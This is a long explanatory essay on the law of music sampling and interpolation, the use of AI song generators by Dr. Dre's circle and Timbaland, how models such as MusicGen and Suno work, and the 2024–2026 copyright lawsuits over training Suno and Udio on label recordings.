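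Instead of sampling an old guitar part, a producer can hire a guitarist to replay it, which is called interpolation. The difference matters legally because a recorded song has two copyrights, one in the composition, usually owned by the songwriters or their publisher, and one in the recording, often owned by a record company. A producer who samples may need permission from both owners, while one who has the part replayed needs it only from the owner of the composition. Section 114(b) of the US Copyright Act lets anyone imitate the sounds on a recording, however closely, as long as they make all the sounds themselves.

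### Two seconds of Funkadelic

"Get Off Your Ass and Jam", by George Clinton and Funkadelic, opens with a four-second riff in which an unaccompanied electric guitar plays the three notes of a chord in very quick succession. According to *Bridgeport Music v. Dimension Films* (2005), a decision of the Sixth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, N.W.A's "100 Miles and Runnin'" contains two seconds of the riff, lowered in pitch and looped to fill 16 beats. The loop appears in five places for about seven seconds each time, so it is part of the sound for about 35 seconds of the four-and-a-half-minute song.

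N.W.A released the song in August 1990 on an EP of the same name. The credits list Dre and DJ Yella as producers of every track, and Dre also raps on this one. He therefore shared responsibility for the record, but the credits don't show which of them chose the riff or operated the sampler. The defendant in the appeal was No Limit Films, which had used the song in the soundtrack of the 1998 film *I Got the Hook Up*.

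In 2001 the publisher Bridgeport Music, Westbound Records and two related companies sued about 800 defendants over samples in rap records. The trial court split their complaint into 476 separate actions, including this one. Bridgeport lost its claim over the composition because in December 1998, eight years after N.W.A released its song, it had licensed the sample to two of the song's original owners and their licensees. Westbound's claim over the recording remained.

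The trial judge rejected this claim too. Courts normally ignore copying that is *de minimis*, or too trivial to matter, and he found that no reasonable juror, even one who knew Clinton's work, would recognise the source of the sample without being told. The three appeal judges said they would have agreed with him under the usual test, but they decided that it did not apply to sampled recordings.

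"Get a license or do not sample," the judges wrote. They relied mainly on the word "entirely" in section 114(b), which exempts a new recording that "consists entirely of an independent fixation of other sounds". Congress had added the word in 1976, and the judges inferred that a recording with even a little copied sound in it falls outside the exemption. They also thought a clear rule would be easy to enforce, and that it would be fair because nobody samples by accident, whereas a composer may reuse a tune without realising that he has heard it before.

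The judges expected licences to stay affordable, since no producer would pay more for a sample than it would cost to replay the part. Their reasoning holds only if a replay is good enough. A producer who wants the particular sound of an old recording can't get it from a new one, and a beginner may not be able to afford a guitarist or a studio.

The judges also considered session musicians, quoting a law review article by Christopher Abramson that called sampling the greatest danger to their profession because "the musician is being replaced with himself". They added that studio musicians and their union favoured the strict rule. But Westbound claimed to own the Funkadelic recording, and a licence fee goes to the owner. Whether the guitarist receives any of it depends on his contract, so the rule protects record companies more reliably than it protects players.

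The judges did not settle whether copying a single note would infringe, and they left the trial court free to consider fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. Musicologize's *Bridgeport Music v. Dimension Films* notes that the rule applies in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, including Nashville. The same page wrongly attributes the decision to the full court, which had declined to rehear the case.

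### A quarter of a second of horns

Another federal appeals court, whose territory includes California, rejected the rule in the Ninth Circuit's *VMG Salsoul v. Ciccone* (2016). Ciccone is Madonna, and the case concerned her 1990 hit "Vogue". VMG Salsoul alleged that her producer, Shep Pettibone, had taken a horn chord lasting 0.23 seconds from "Love Break", a song he had recorded in the early 1980s. The defendants disputed that he had sampled anything, but at this stage the judges had to assume that Salsoul's evidence was right. On that assumption, Pettibone did the following:

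1. He filtered out the other instruments to isolate the horns.
2. He raised the chord by a semitone.
3. He cut it slightly short and added effects, including a longer echo.
4. He duplicated it and shortened one of the copies to make a quick double hit.
5. He mixed the results with many other instruments.

The chord appears only five times in the radio version, counting single and double hits. The judges listened to both songs and concluded that an average audience would not recognise the chord as coming from "Love Break". Salsoul's own expert had unintentionally supported that conclusion. He first reported that Pettibone had copied a single hit and a double hit, then changed his mind when he heard the horns without the other instruments. If a trained musician looking for copied sounds could misidentify them, an ordinary listener was unlikely to do better.

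The majority also thought the Sixth Circuit had made a logical mistake. The copyright in a recording does not cover a new recording made entirely of new sounds, but that doesn't mean it covers every recording that contains some of the old ones. Similarly, "if it has rained, the grass is not dry" doesn't imply that the grass is dry whenever it hasn't rained, since somebody may have watered it. The majority found further support in a 1976 congressional report, which described infringement as reproducing "all or any substantial portion" of the recorded sounds.

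Judge Barry Silverman dissented. He argued that the defendants took the horns they wanted when they could have paid for a licence or hired players, and that taking only a little does not excuse theft. He added that Congress had left the Sixth Circuit's rule alone for eleven years. The majority replied that copyright protects an artist's expression and does not exist to reward the labour of making it, so saving the cost of a musician is not in itself infringement.

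The majority's reading of the statute is more convincing, because an exemption for imitations would be an odd way for Congress to ban trivial copying. But in his dissent, Silverman identifies a real weakness in the test, which favours producers who disguise a sample well, even when the sample serves exactly the purpose they wanted it for.

The Supreme Court had not resolved the disagreement as of 2026, according to Musicologize's *VMG Salsoul, LLC v. Ciccone*. Under the Ninth Circuit's test, Westbound would probably have lost, given the trial judge's finding about whether the riff was recognisable. The same two seconds may therefore infringe in Nashville but not in California, where N.W.A recorded the song. People in the music business change sides on this question. As the Sixth Circuit judges put it, "today's sampler is tomorrow's samplee". The lawyer Richard Busch argued for Westbound in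 2005 and for Madonna's side in 2016.

### Licensing and the replayed parts on *The Chronic*

Dre released *The Chronic*, his first solo album, in December 1992, before the *Bridgeport* ruling, so that case can't explain how he made it. An earlier case, *Grand Upright v. Warner* (1991), is more relevant. The federal trial judge in New York began his opinion with "Thou shalt not steal". The legal commentator Charles Cronin calls the opinion "dreadful", and even the Sixth Circuit judges declined to rely on it because it contained no analysis, but they credited it with a significant increase in requests for licences. By 1993, clearinghouses were approving samples for agreed fees, and many artists routinely sought permission.

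The music school Recording Arts writes in a blog post that producers also sampled less, though it gives no figures. It argues that this gave Dre an advantage, since he could get permission to sample famous records and also have parts replayed.

Dre used both samples and live musicians on *The Chronic*. In Ambrosia for Heads' *Warren G Details His Many Contributions To The Chronic*, the rapper and producer Warren G recalls finding the two samples for "Let Me Ride", by Bill Withers and by Clinton's other band, Parliament, on a compilation in a record shop. Dre then pieced them together. For other parts of the album, he brought in musicians to play over samples or replay them completely. An interviewee in Spin describes the style as "more or less replayed P-Funk", meaning Clinton's music. According to Reverb's *When Hip-Hop Went Hi-Fi*, Dre had already worked with musicians such as Colin Wolfe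 on N.W.A's last album, and he took the mixture of live playing and sampling further on *The Chronic*.

The songwriting credits for "Let Me Ride" and another single, "Dre Day", include Clinton and other members of his bands. Replaying a part instead of sampling it avoids the need to license the recording, but the producer must still credit the original songwriters because the new player is using their composition. A replay also employs a musician, so some session players gained work from the pressure to license samples.

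Besides his concerns about money and law, Dre wanted live players because he didn't want to risk someone else sampling the same song, the bassist Mike Elizondo told Guitar World. Anyone could buy an old record and sample it, so having his own musicians play new parts gave Dre material that other producers didn't have. Elizondo met Dre in 1997 and began playing with a guitarist and a keyboardist while Dre worked his drum machine.

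Sampling could be very expensive for a producer with less bargaining power. DJ Khalil sampled the Canadian rock band Klaatu for G-Unit's "Lay You Down", and the band took all of the publishing income, according to HotNewHipHop's *DJ Khalil On How Kendrick Lamar Influences Him, Dr. Dre Update*. The album went quadruple platinum, but he earned nothing from it. Replaying Klaatu's music would not have helped, since the band would still have had a claim to the composition. He began recording new live music and treating it as he would an old record.

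The second premise of Dre's argument, that resistance to the older machines was mistaken, is only partly true of sampling. People who said that sampling could not produce good music were wrong, but the owners who said that producers should ask permission and pay largely succeeded, and hip-hop survived. The sampler is therefore a good precedent for musicians who adopt AI but a poor one for AI companies that don't pay for recordings. The precedent is inexact because copying a recording to train a model resembles sampling, while the model's output may be closer to a replay, with the style of a record but none of its actual sound.

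### Dre as a rights holder

Dre has defended his own recordings vigorously. In April 2000 he sued Napster, a service that let users search one another's music collections and download songs for free. He had told Napster to remove his recordings, and it had replied that it could remove only users he identified as infringers. According to Pollstar's *Dre Targets Students In Suit*, he asked the court to shut Napster down and award him $100,000 for each copied title, about $10 million in all. The metal band Metallica, which had sued two weeks earlier with the same lawyer, Howard King, had named universities as defendants. Dre's suit also targeted users, which The Register's *Napster rapped by rapper* (2000) suggested was a scare tactic.

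In May he gave Napster a list of 239,612 users who he said were sharing 935,509 copies of 34 songs, or about four copies per user. He asked the company to block the files but leave the users' accounts open, according to MTV's *Dr. Dre Moves To Block MP3 Files, Not Napster Users*. King supplied a digital signature for each file to make this possible. Metallica had not supplied signatures, and the band's fans were angry when Napster blocked more than 300,000 accounts. The Quietus' *How The Music Industry Took On Napster And (Not Everyone) Lost* quotes Dre's reason for suing, "I don't like people stealing my music," and dates the settlement to July 2001.

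Lucasfilm sued Dre in the same month that he sued Napster. The film company said he had opened his album *2001* with the THX "Deep Note", the swelling electronic chord that cinemas played before films. It alleged that he had used the sound after asking for a licence and being "unequivocally denied" one, according to Hits Daily Double's *Forgot About George*. If the allegation was true, Dre was insisting that others get permission to use his recordings after ignoring Lucasfilm's refusal himself.

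He also sued over *The Chronic*. Loeb & Loeb's *Young v. Wideawake Death Row Entertainment, LLC* (2010) describes his claims that a company had failed to pay him royalties and had released a remastered version of the album without his permission. The court dismissed some of his claims, including one based on his right to control the commercial use of his identity.

Dre's 2023 dispute with Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican member of Congress, was about his right to refuse permission at any price, rather than lost sales. On 9 January she posted a video of herself at the Capitol, set to the music of "Still D.R.E." without its lyrics. Fortune (2023) reported that King sent her a letter the same day, demanding written confirmation within two days that she had stopped using Dre's music. Twitter disabled the video within hours, after a report from the copyright owner. In a statement quoted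 by Snopes, Dre said "I don't license my music to politicians" and called Greene especially divisive and hateful.

The evidence doesn't show that Dre is a hypocrite for using AI. Napster's users and Greene copied his recordings and gave them to other people, whereas a generative model may never reproduce a recognisable piece of one. Dre's position would be consistent if he thinks that training a model is like a bassist learning from old Parliament records. He could also think that AI companies should pay for training data and still use their software, just as he used samplers while expecting payment for his own work. As The Next Web noted, neither he nor Iovine said what should happen to artists whose recordings ended up in the models.

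## Timbaland, Suno and what an AI generator does with an unfinished track

Dre hasn't said which AI software he uses, so the best available example is Timbaland, whom Iovine named in the same interview. Timbaland, a producer who made his name with Missy Elliott, Aaliyah and Justin Timberlake, uploads unfinished music to Suno, a commercial song generator, and keeps what he likes of the result. This resembles the little Dre has said about his own practice, though Dre may use other software, and in quite a different way.

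### Timbaland's work with Suno

Suno can make a complete song from a typed request, but Timbaland became obsessed with it in 2024, when the company began letting users upload their own recordings. He was soon spending more than ten hours a day reworking beats from his archive, according to Rolling Stone India's *Timbaland Embraces AI Music Production, Announces Partnership with Start-Up Suno*. Suno made him a creative adviser and offered more than $100,000 in prizes for remixes of one of his songs. He said he never generated songs from text alone, and that musicians had nothing to fear because his method required a human recording. But other Suno users can generate songs without one.

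Timbaland told the New York Times that Suno could "add on to my melody" and leave him with "a whole other song structure", according to remarks collected by the fan site The Timbaland Passion in *TaTa Taktumi & Timbaland Are Cooking Up A Full A.I. Album* (2025). A drum machine does neither of these things, but he also described asking for a snare with "a fat bottom", which is much closer to ordinary studio work.

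Michigan Public quotes Timbaland saying in March 2025 that he had thought his career was over, because his drums didn't "hit the same way in this generation", and describes Suno as his way out of writer's block. Dre attributed trouble creating to people who see AI as a threat, but Timbaland had that trouble too, and it was one of his reasons for taking up AI.

### How a generative music model works

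Suno does not publish its design, so research models are a better guide to how such software works. One of the simplest is MusicGen, which Meta released in 2023. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) uses it as the main worked example.

The software first compresses the music. In MusicGen, a second of recorded sound starts as 32,000 numbers. An encoder splits them into 50 frames of 640 numbers and replaces each frame with four codes, so a second of music becomes 200 codes. Each code is the number of an entry in a table of 2,048, so it takes up 11 bits. A second of music therefore takes up 2,200 bits, about a hundredth of what the LM-1 needed for a second of drum sound.

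Each of the four codes after the first corrects the error left by the earlier ones. If a frame were the single number 6.84 and the first table held only whole numbers, the nearest entry would be 7, which is too high by 0.16. If the second table held tenths, its best entry would be −0.2, bringing the total to 6.8, and a third table of hundredths could supply the remaining 0.04. A real frame is a list of many numbers, and the tables' entries come from training, but the first code still gives a rough version of the sound and the others add detail.

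Next, the model learns which codes tend to follow which. During training it receives the codes of a real recording up to some point and assigns a probability to every possible next code. The training program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct code, and adjusts the model to reduce it, which makes the correct code more probable. A model that guessed blindly would give the correct code a probability of 1/2,048, for a penalty of 11 bits, while one that gave it 1/4 would have a penalty of 2 bits. Qwen-Music, a song generator from 2026, was trained on more than five million hours of audio, which would take about 570 years to play.

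To generate music, the model draws the next code at random according to its probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Because of the random draw, the same request can produce a different piece each time. Thirty seconds of music needs 6,000 codes, which MusicGen produces in 1,503 steps. It staggers the four streams of codes, like voices entering one after another in a canon, so that it can predict one code from each stream at once.

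Developers call the information that steers these predictions conditioning. To follow a text request, the software needs a link between words and sounds. One way to create this link is to train a network to give a recording and its description similar numerical representations, as MuLan learned to do from 44 million recordings. *Muse* (2026) describes a more direct method, which adds 16,384 audio codes to an ordinary language model's vocabulary so that the words of the request and the sounds of the song form a single sequence.

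An uploaded recording is much more specific than a description. The encoder can turn it into codes, which the model can then continue as if it had generated the opening itself. ACE-Step 1.5, a song generator that anyone can download, instead processes the description, the lyrics and the tone colour of a reference recording separately before combining them, according to *Ghost in the Encoder* (2026). *HeartMuLa* (2026) describes controlling a song by style, lyrics and reference audio at once as an open challenge, so users can't yet count on all three to work well together.

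Finally, a decoder turns the codes back into sound. It was trained to reconstruct real recordings from their codes, so it can also produce sound from a new sequence the model has generated.

Diffusion is the main alternative to predicting codes in order. In training, software adds random noise to a compressed recording, and the model learns to predict the noise so that it can be subtracted. To generate a piece, the model starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the request. A model like MusicGen works from the beginning of a piece to the end, whereas each diffusion step revises the whole excerpt. Modrzejewski and colleagues cite one comparison that used the same data and architecture for both methods and found neither better overall.

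Many newer song generators combine a language model with a diffusion model. In ACE-Step 1.5, the language model plans the song and the diffusion model produces the sound. Song and Zhao (2026) report in *ACE-Step 1.5* that it makes a full song in under ten seconds on a consumer graphics card, and that a musician can adapt it to their own style with just a few songs. Stewart (2026) writes in *How AI Music Works* that Suno "appears" to combine the methods too, but this is an outsider's inference.

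Some developers also train their models further by rewarding outputs that listeners or an automated judge prefer. Modrzejewski and colleagues compared 25 song generators from 2025 and 2026, 11 of which had received this training. This training can make the outputs less varied, which is a drawback for a producer who hopes the software will surprise him.

### An unfinished beat from upload to finished track

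Suppose a producer has programmed an eight-second, four-bar loop of drums and bass but can't think of a tune to go over it. She uploads the loop to Suno, which accepts up to 60 seconds of audio from free users and eight minutes from subscribers, according to Suno's *How to Use*. She can then ask for a cover, which reworks the recording, or an extension, which continues it. Suno's *What does Upload Audio do?* gives a similar example, in which the user confirms that they own a four-bar drum loop and extends it into an instrumental track.

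She chooses to extend the loop and types a request for slow soul music with a muted trumpet. Her request specifies the instrument and the mood, but the model supplies the trumpet's notes and phrasing, the chords underneath and the points where other instruments enter. She generates eight versions. The trumpet wanders in most of them, but the sixth has a phrase she likes.

If none had suited her, she could have reworded the request. Some generators also let users set how closely the output follows the upload. Stable Audio's guide *Prompting with audio* describes one slider for the recording's influence and another for the text's.

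She now splits the sixth version into stems, keeps the trumpet and puts it over her original drums and bass. She moves the phrase two bars later, repeats it and cuts its last note. *Introducing Studio 2.0* (Phipps, 2026) describes an editing program that Suno sells for this kind of work.

| Step | Who decides the melody | Who decides the performance | Who decides the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
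| Upload | Nobody yet, apart from her bass line | The producer, who programmed the drums and bass | The producer, for four bars |
| Request | Nobody yet | The producer, but only the instrument and mood | Nobody yet |
| Generation | The model | The model | The model |
| Selection | The producer, from eight tunes by the model | The producer, who gets the playing that comes with the tune | The producer, from eight arrangements by the model |
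| Stem separation | No change | No change | The producer, who drops every layer except the trumpet |
| Editing | The model, apart from her cut and repeat | The model | The producer |

She arranged most of the AI-assisted track, but the model generated its tune and trumpet playing, so the comparison with a drum machine fits only part of what she did.

She could do more of the work herself. Suno's editing program accepts MIDI, a format that stores notes instead of sound, as a prompt for new audio. If she wrote the trumpet tune in MIDI, the model would supply only the performance. *SongEcho* (2026) presents a similar research method that generates a cover version around an existing melody. Or she could keep the model's tune and hire a trumpeter to replay it. The record would then contain no AI sound, but its melody would still come from AI.

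Samuel Smith, a singer-songwriter in London, took a version of this last route because Parkinson's disease had largely stopped him from playing the guitar. Hasnath (2026), in *AI is splitting the music world*, reports that Smith hummed rough melodies for an instrumental called "Horizon" and uploaded them to Suno and its competitor Udio. He often needed 50, 100 or 150 attempts and a lot of editing to get something close to his own music. He then played the demos to session musicians, who recorded the piece. Smith also played on the recording when his arm loosened for about ten minutes in the studio. None of the generated audio went into the final mix.

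### TaTa and the beat by K Fresh

Besides finishing old beats, Timbaland launched Stage Zero, an AI entertainment company, in June 2025 with the film producer Rocky Mudaliar and his creative partner, Zayd Portillo. Its first act was TaTa, an AI-generated singer. According to Rolling Stone India's *Timbaland’s New Artist Is Young, Photogenic — and Not Human* (2025), they make her songs by uploading a demo that Timbaland made conventionally, having Suno expand it, and adding human-written lyrics. TaTa's voice first appeared by chance in a song that Suno generated, and Suno's Personas feature lets them reuse it. The article describes Stage Zero as entirely independent of Suno, but Timbaland advises Suno and, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Timbaland launches AI music company Stage Zero, with first AI artist, TaTa*, so does Portillo.

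At the launch, Timbaland called TaTa a "living, learning, autonomous music artist". Later that year he told the New York Times that people did 80 to 85 percent of the creative work. The second description fits the workflow much better, although he didn't say how he arrived at the figure. Even if the figure is right, a listener can't work out from it how much of the sound is human. TaTa's voice comes from the model, and if Suno also re-creates the instruments from the demo, all of the audio could be AI-generated even though people wrote the words and music.

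Timbaland has also said that AI cut his production time "from three months to two days", according to NextShark's *Timbaland debuts an AI-generated ‘Asian’ pop singer*. He told the New York Times that a musician can lose the spark of an idea while waiting "to call people". Some of those people are presumably musicians, so he saves time partly by not hiring them.

TaTa's first single, "Glitch x Pulse", came out on 14 October 2025, and many listeners called it "soulless", according to The Express Tribune's *Timbaland unveils AI star TaTa Taktumi in soulless new music video* (2025). By July 2026 Timbaland's claims were more modest. In Alabama Public Radio's *Timbaland and Chloe Bailey discuss their new mixtape 'Resurrection'* (2026), he calls AI "an assistant" and "a copilot", and says it needs regulation and should not be "blended in with Spotify". He also suggests that a singer could earn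 money by letting fans make songs with the singer's voice, as long as the singer controls how it is used.

Stage Zero had begun with a dispute over permission. Days after Timbaland announced TaTa, a video spread of him feeding Suno a beat by the producer K Fresh, who had not agreed to it. The output kept K Fresh's producer tag, a short audio clip identifying who made the beat, and added the rapper C-Red, according to The Source's *Timbaland Slammed for Allegedly Using Producer’s Beats to Train AI Without Permission*. Timbaland first defended the output as a remix and said the rapper Ghostface Killah had been interested in the beat, Hot 97 reported.

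K Fresh and his lawyer then published a letter that gave Timbaland and Suno 24 hours to respond. They wanted a public apology, proof that Suno had removed the beat from its model and training data, and a way for artists to opt out, according to Stereogum's *Timbaland Apologizes To Producer Amid AI Record Label Controversy*. Timbaland apologised in less than four hours. He said he had thought the artist who sent him the song owned all of it, and that he had not released the result or made money from it. He said "I should have done my due diligence" but maintained that he had not broken the law.

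The letter also said that K Fresh's music was now permanently part of Suno's training model, and The Source's headline made a similar accusation. The video doesn't establish this. Uploading a recording to guide one song, which is called conditioning, doesn't change the model. Suno could have stored the beat and trained on it later, but the published exchange contains no evidence that it did. The surviving tag is better evidence that a generator can follow an upload closely enough to reproduce the maker's signature. In *How To*, its guide to the upload feature, Suno had promised to block copyrighted works, but it did not block this one.

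Some people defended Timbaland by pointing to hip-hop's long tradition of sampling, according to Hot 97. That tradition has included asking for permission since the early 1990s, and K Fresh complained that nobody had asked him. Timbaland was more careful with his own material. Michigan Public reports that he asked a Rolling Stone writer not to publish the prompts he typed into Suno, in case copyright didn't protect them.

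### The claim about secret users

The reaction to Timbaland gives other producers a good reason to keep quiet about using AI, and secrecy would be easy. ACE-Step 1.5 runs on a home computer, so no software company needs to know that someone has used it. If a producer has musicians replay the output, the record contains no generated sound. Iovine and Dre are therefore probably right that some producers hide their use of AI, but it is much less certain that "a lot" do.

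Suno says "Grammy-winning artists" used its editing program to make "chart-topping hits", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches Studio 2.0 with MIDI support, an AI chat bar*. If this is true, and if those artists haven't said so publicly, it supports Iovine. But Suno was advertising a product, and the report doesn't name the artists. They may also have used the program for something other than generating music, since it includes tools for separating stems and adding effects. Some artists have been open about using AI, including Tyga, in 101.1 The Beat's *Tyga Says He Used AI To Make New Album* (2026), and David Guetta and Grimes, according to The Next Web.

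An anonymous survey of producers would be better evidence than anecdotes, but neither Iovine nor Dre cited one. It would have to distinguish mixing aids from song generation, and ask producers whether they have released records containing generated music and whether they have told anyone. It would also need to sample producers in general, because a company that sells AI tools and surveys its own customers will overestimate how many producers use them.

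### Whether choosing among outputs is authorship

Smith doesn't think AI wrote his music. "I upload my lyrics; AI doesn't create my lyrics," he told Hasnath, and he said the same of his melodies. His case is strong because he supplied the tune, rejected most of what he heard and had musicians perform the result. Timbaland also starts with his own music, but he welcomes AI additions to the melody and structure, so he would have a weaker claim to have written everything on the finished track.

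Choosing is also a large part of a producer's job. A producer may ask a singer for twenty takes and use one, and the record can depend on that choice. Chloe Bailey, who made the *Resurrection* mixtape with Timbaland, told Alabama Public Radio that his expertise and his ear can't be replicated. On this view, someone with a good ear who listens to a hundred generated versions and picks the best one has done real musical work, since most people would have picked a worse one.

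The objection is that choosing leaves too much of the music to the software. Picking one version out of 128 equals seven yes-or-no choices, whereas programming a four-bar drum pattern can take 192. The count is a crude measure, since one inspired choice can be worth more than a hundred routine ones, and a producer who uploads a beat and edits the result makes many other choices. But it does show why typing a request and quickly picking a result is a weak basis for calling oneself the composer. Phipps, who manages Suno's editing program, partly agrees, writing that musicians put themselves into their work through "hundreds of tiny instinctive choices" and that text prompts are "no substitute" for playing a part.

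Michigan Public's critic objects for a different reason, arguing that personal style comes from trial and error as well as taste. The critic says Timbaland is great because he formed his taste through observation and practice, which Suno lets people avoid. Ruaidhri Mannion, who teaches at Brunel University of London, told Hasnath that relying too much on the technology could interfere with how musicians learn from failure and frustration, though he welcomed tools that give people the confidence to approach an ensemble. This worry is more serious for beginners than for Timbaland or Dre, who had decades of practice before these generators existed and can use it to judge the output.

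A producer who picks a singer's best take has helped to make the record but hasn't sung on it. Similarly, the producer with the trumpet phrase can fairly say that she produced and arranged her track, whoever legally owns it. But she didn't compose the tune, and unless she rewrites it substantially, there is no human composer to credit.

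## The lawsuits over recordings used to train AI music generators

No American court has yet decided whether a company may train a music generator on other people's recordings without permission. Universal, Sony and Warner, the three largest record companies, sued Suno and its competitor Udio over this in June 2024. Warner has since settled with both companies, and Universal has settled with Udio. As of December 2026, Universal and Sony are still suing Suno, and Sony is still suing Udio. Suno lost a case in Germany in July 2026, in which the judges applied both German and American law.

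### The complaints and what the companies admit

The Recording Industry Association of America, the labels' trade body, coordinated the two suits. The complaint against Suno, filed in Massachusetts, named 560 recordings. The labels object to Suno's copying of recordings to train its models. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube*, they are not currently alleging that Suno's songs infringe, but that could change if further evidence shows that the songs reproduce parts of their recordings. One likely reason is that US law lets anyone imitate the sounds on a record, so an AI song can closely resemble a record without infringing the copyright in the recording.

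Suno and Udio hardly dispute that they copied recordings. Suno admitted training its software on "tens of millions of instances of different kinds of recordings", which presumably included the labels' own, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future*. PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Suno again admitted taking audio from YouTube with a downloading program. Udio has made a similar admission.

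Their main defence is fair use. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge denies Sony Music bid to add over 30,000 recordings*, Udio describes its copying as a "back-end technological process, invisible to the public", that leads to a new, non-infringing product. Both companies also accuse the labels of misusing copyright to extend a monopoly over music.

The labels also object to how the companies obtained the files, and fair use is not a defense to that claim. YouTube hides the address of each media file behind a frequently changing code, the "rolling cipher", and US law forbids people to circumvent technology that controls access to a copyrighted work. Suno argues that the cipher restricts copying, not access, because anyone can play a YouTube video. In August 2026 Judge F. Dennis Saylor allowed the labels to pursue the claim against Suno but said he would need evidence about how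 the downloading tools work. Suno could therefore owe damages for the downloads even if its training is ruled fair use.

### The hacked source code

In July 2026 a hacker gave the news site 404 Media some of Suno's source code, apparently from 2023 and 2024. The site's article *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius* lists the datasets described in the code. Two that appear to come from YouTube Music contained 266,041 hours of audio. Suno had also taken 62,117 hours from the stock library Pond5, 19,514 from a library of sheet music and recordings, 17,615 from the lyrics site Genius, 12,287 from the streaming service Deezer, and smaller amounts from elsewhere. If the datasets don't overlap, they add up to about 382,000 hours, or 44 years of continuous listening.

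One file listed 2,013,545 clips from YouTube Music, and a dataset with the same name totaled 113,879 hours. That is about 3.4 minutes per clip, so Suno seems to have taken whole songs. But the list must be incomplete, because even 20 million songs of that length would total more than 1.1 million hours.

The hack revealed less to the labels than to the public. Suno had told the labels in May 2025 that it downloaded audio from YouTube, and the court case gave them access to the training data, where fingerprinting software found tens of thousands of their recordings. More damagingly, the code shows Suno also got material from Deezer and Pond5, which both charge for access. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno scraped YouTube, Deezer to train AI, hacked code reveals* points out that Suno had told the court it respected paywalls. The code doesn't show how Suno got the material from those two sites,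 so it doesn't prove the statement false. Suno said the code was outdated and that it had trained on publicly available files.

### Licences, new suits and the position in December 2026

Universal settled with Udio in October 2025 and agreed to license a planned AI music service. Warner settled with Udio in November, and then with Suno on 25 November. *Warner Music, Suno Settle AI Suit, Unveil Partnership* (Varona, 2025) describes the Suno deal as a music creation partnership. Complete Music Update (2026) reports that BMG has since licensed music to Suno. Udio has also signed with Merlin, which licenses music for independent labels, and with the National Music Publishers' Association, whose president said Udio had "accepted that it needs permission". Two months before that deal, Udio had told the court in Sony's case that its copying was fair use.

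Suno says it built its v6 model, released in September 2026, from scratch using only licensed music. Universal and Sony argue that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music, according to *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026).

After finding more of their recordings in the training data, the labels tried to add 61,026 of them to the first Suno case. Saylor refused because he wanted to decide fair use without further delay, and in September the labels filed a second suit over 60,202 recordings. At the maximum award for wilful infringement, $150,000 per work, damages would be about $9 billion, more than the $5.4 billion at which investors valued Suno in June. At the ordinary minimum of $750 per work, damages would be about $45 million. This wide range gives both sides reasons to settle before a judge rules.

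| Case | Subject | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Universal and Sony v. Suno, first suit | 560 recordings and the YouTube downloads | The main motions, including those on fair use, are due on 22 June 2027 |
| Universal and Sony v. Suno, second suit | 60,202 recordings | Suno has asked the judge to pause it |
| Sony v. Udio | 333 works and the YouTube downloads | Udio must hand over a sample of its user logs by 18 December |
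| Independent artists v. Suno | Training, outputs and downloads | Most claims survived Suno's motion to dismiss |
| Round Hill v. Suno | Hundreds of songs | Filed in August |
| Jason Isbell and others v. Suno | Musicians' names, voices and identities | Sixteen more plaintiffs joined in November |
| GEMA v. Suno, Germany | Six songs | GEMA won in July, but the judgment was open to appeal |

PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) gives the schedule for the Suno cases, and Bot Mutiny's *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs* (2026) describes the order to Udio. The logs record what users typed and received, so they could show how often people ask Udio to imitate particular artists.

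Round Hill, an investment company that owns song rights, sued Suno and the AI company Anthropic separately, for up to $1 billion each. Round Hill's catalogue includes the Goo Goo Dolls' "Iris" and James Brown's "I Got You (I Feel Good)", according to Music Week's *Round Hill Music sues Suno and Anthropic in the US*. The Suno complaint relies partly on the hack, which indicated that Suno had used another company's proxies, or intermediary computers, to collect songs from YouTube. *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement* (Chen, 2026) reports that in November the owners of rights to tracks by Elvis Presley and Eminem also sued Suno. Dre produced some of Eminem's best-known records.

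### The four fair-use factors

An American judge deciding whether copying is fair weighs four factors together, without a fixed formula.

1. **The purpose of the copying.** Judges ask whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose. Suno sells subscriptions, so its use is commercial. It says that it copied songs to extract statistical patterns, which is a very different purpose from listening. The labels can answer that the patterns are for making more music, which people will listen to for the same reasons.
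2. **The nature of the work.** Creative works get stronger protection than factual ones, so this factor favours the labels.
3. **The amount copied.** Suno copied whole recordings. That usually counts against a defendant, but less so if the new purpose requires it, and a model can't learn how a song develops over three minutes from a two-second excerpt.
4. **The effect on the market.** Judges ask whether the copying harms the market for the original, including markets the owner might reasonably enter later.

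The first and fourth fair use factors, the purpose of the use and its effect on the market, will probably decide the music cases, because neither side can do much to change a court's findings on the other two.

### Whether competition from AI songs counts as harm

The clearest harm would be an AI song so close to an existing one that people play it instead. The labels aren't relying on that harm in the Massachusetts case, so they need a broader theory, called market dilution. For example, a student who wants two hours of quiet piano music might get it from a generator. The music may not resemble any pianist's recording, but pianists lose the plays, and the generator could make the music only because its developer had copied thousands of piano recordings.

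The labels have a strong argument here. The law allows some copying because such copying still leaves artists with a reason to create. A machine that has learned from nearly every available recording could weaken that reason, because it can produce music in almost any genre at almost no cost. Vince Chhabria, a federal judge in California, took this view of AI in general in *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025). The case was about books, but he included songs among the things AI could flood the market with. The US Copyright Office also supported the theory in a 2025 report on AI training.

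Suno's best reply is that copyright has never protected anyone from competition itself. A young pianist who learned from old records may also take listeners away from the people who made them. Another California judge, William Alsup, rejected the dilution argument in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), also about books. He compared it to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well could lead to competing books. Suno could add that the law already permits deliberate imitations of a recording, so it would be strange to treat an AI song that imitates nobody as more harmful.

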